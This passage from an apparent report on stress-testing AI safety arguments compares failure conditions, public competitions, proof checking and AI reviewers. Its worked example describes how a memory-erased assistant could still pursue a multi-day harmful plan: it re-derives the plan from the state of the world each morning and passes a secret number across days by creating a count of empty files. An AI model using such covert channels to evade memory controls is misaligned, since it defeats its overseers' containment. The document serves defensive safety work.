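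Developers can also say in advance what observation would make them give up a safety argument. This makes it harder to dismiss a counterexample later as a special case. The Alignment Research Center partly does this in its plan for analysing networks. It acknowledges that nobody has turned one of the plan's five ingredients, which is optional, into a well-defined conjecture. It also says that continuing to fail at simple examples of identifying structure would be "a huge red flag". But it sets no deadline, so supporters could always ask for more time.

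HAWK-256, a small version of the HAWK signature scheme, was a better test. Its designers published it as a target for attacks, and people expected breaking it to take about 2^64 operations. When someone recovered keys in 2^38 operations, there was little room to dispute that the attack counted. Developers of a new AI architecture could similarly publish a small, harmless model with a precise claim about what it can't do.

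Obeying a failure condition could be much harder than writing one. People approved the Nimrod safety case even though it recorded many unresolved hazards. A useful condition should therefore also specify who will stop the project if it is met. There is little direct evidence about how well such conditions work.

### One argument through all the methods

Suppose a company designs an assistant that forgets everything each night. It argues that the assistant can't carry out a seriously harmful plan, for three reasons:

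1. Such a plan would take more than a day.
2. To follow a plan for more than a day, the assistant would have to remember it.
3. The company erases the assistant's memory every night.

An engineer makes an assumption list and writes down everything that persists overnight, including shared files, sent emails, and the conversation logs the company uses to retrain the assistant every week. Step 3 covers none of these, so the argument has a model mismatch, and the company cuts off all three.

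A critic then describes a possible failure. The assistant starts each morning in the same state, so it can think of the same plan again. It sees from the state of the world how much is already done, and does the next part. It can therefore carry out a plan over several days without remembering anything, so step 2 is wrong.

A proof checker might also have exposed this flaw, depending on how the engineers modeled the assistant. If the model allows the assistant's actions on Monday to affect what it sees on Tuesday, nobody will be able to complete a proof of step 2. But if the model treats each day's input as unrelated to the day before, the engineers can prove step 2 for the model even though it is false of the real assistant.

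The company now redesigns the assistant so that it works on a different, unrelated project each day. An AI reviewer compares the written argument with the code and notices that the nightly erasure skips any conversation still open at midnight, which it could not have found from the argument alone.

After fixing the code, the company holds a public competition. It releases a small version of the assistant and gives it a random six-digit number. Contestants win if they can get the assistant to report the number the next day. Nobody had listed the number of files as a kind of memory, but one contestant has the assistant create a certain number of empty files, which it can count in the morning.

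The company closes this gap and commits in advance to withdraw the argument if, in the same test, the assistant recovers the number even once in 1,000 attempts. A blind guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so guessing would cause a false alarm in only about 0.1% of such tests.

Even if the assistant passes the memory tests, step 1 could still make the guarantee meaningless. A plan that takes 60 hours would fit into a day if the assistant became three times as fast. The memory tests can't detect this, so the company needs another failure condition, based on how much work the assistant can do in a day.

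### Which methods reach which failures

The table gives the best evidence for each method. "Evidence missing" means the method might work on that kind of failure, but the cases above don't show that it does.

| Method | Faulty proof | Model mismatch | Empty guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Evidence missing | Weak outside the component being tested | Good: SIKE and HAWK | Several years |
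| Machine-checked proof | Good, if the checker works and somebody runs it | Weak: missed reflection attack on TLS 1.3 | Evidence missing | Expert time to check the theorem's wording |
| Proposing and breaking | Some, for steps in informal arguments | Some, but nobody knows how many of the stories would come true | Evidence missing | Researchers' time |
| AI reviewers | Some: Guan and Yogev's preprint | Weak for omissions | Some: HAWK | Computing, and human time to check the results |
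| Assumption list | Evidence missing | Only in hindsight: SSH and Bluetooth | Evidence missing | A few days' work, by a rough guess |
| Advance failure condition | Evidence missing | Evidence missing | One case: HAWK-256 | Having to stop if the condition is met |
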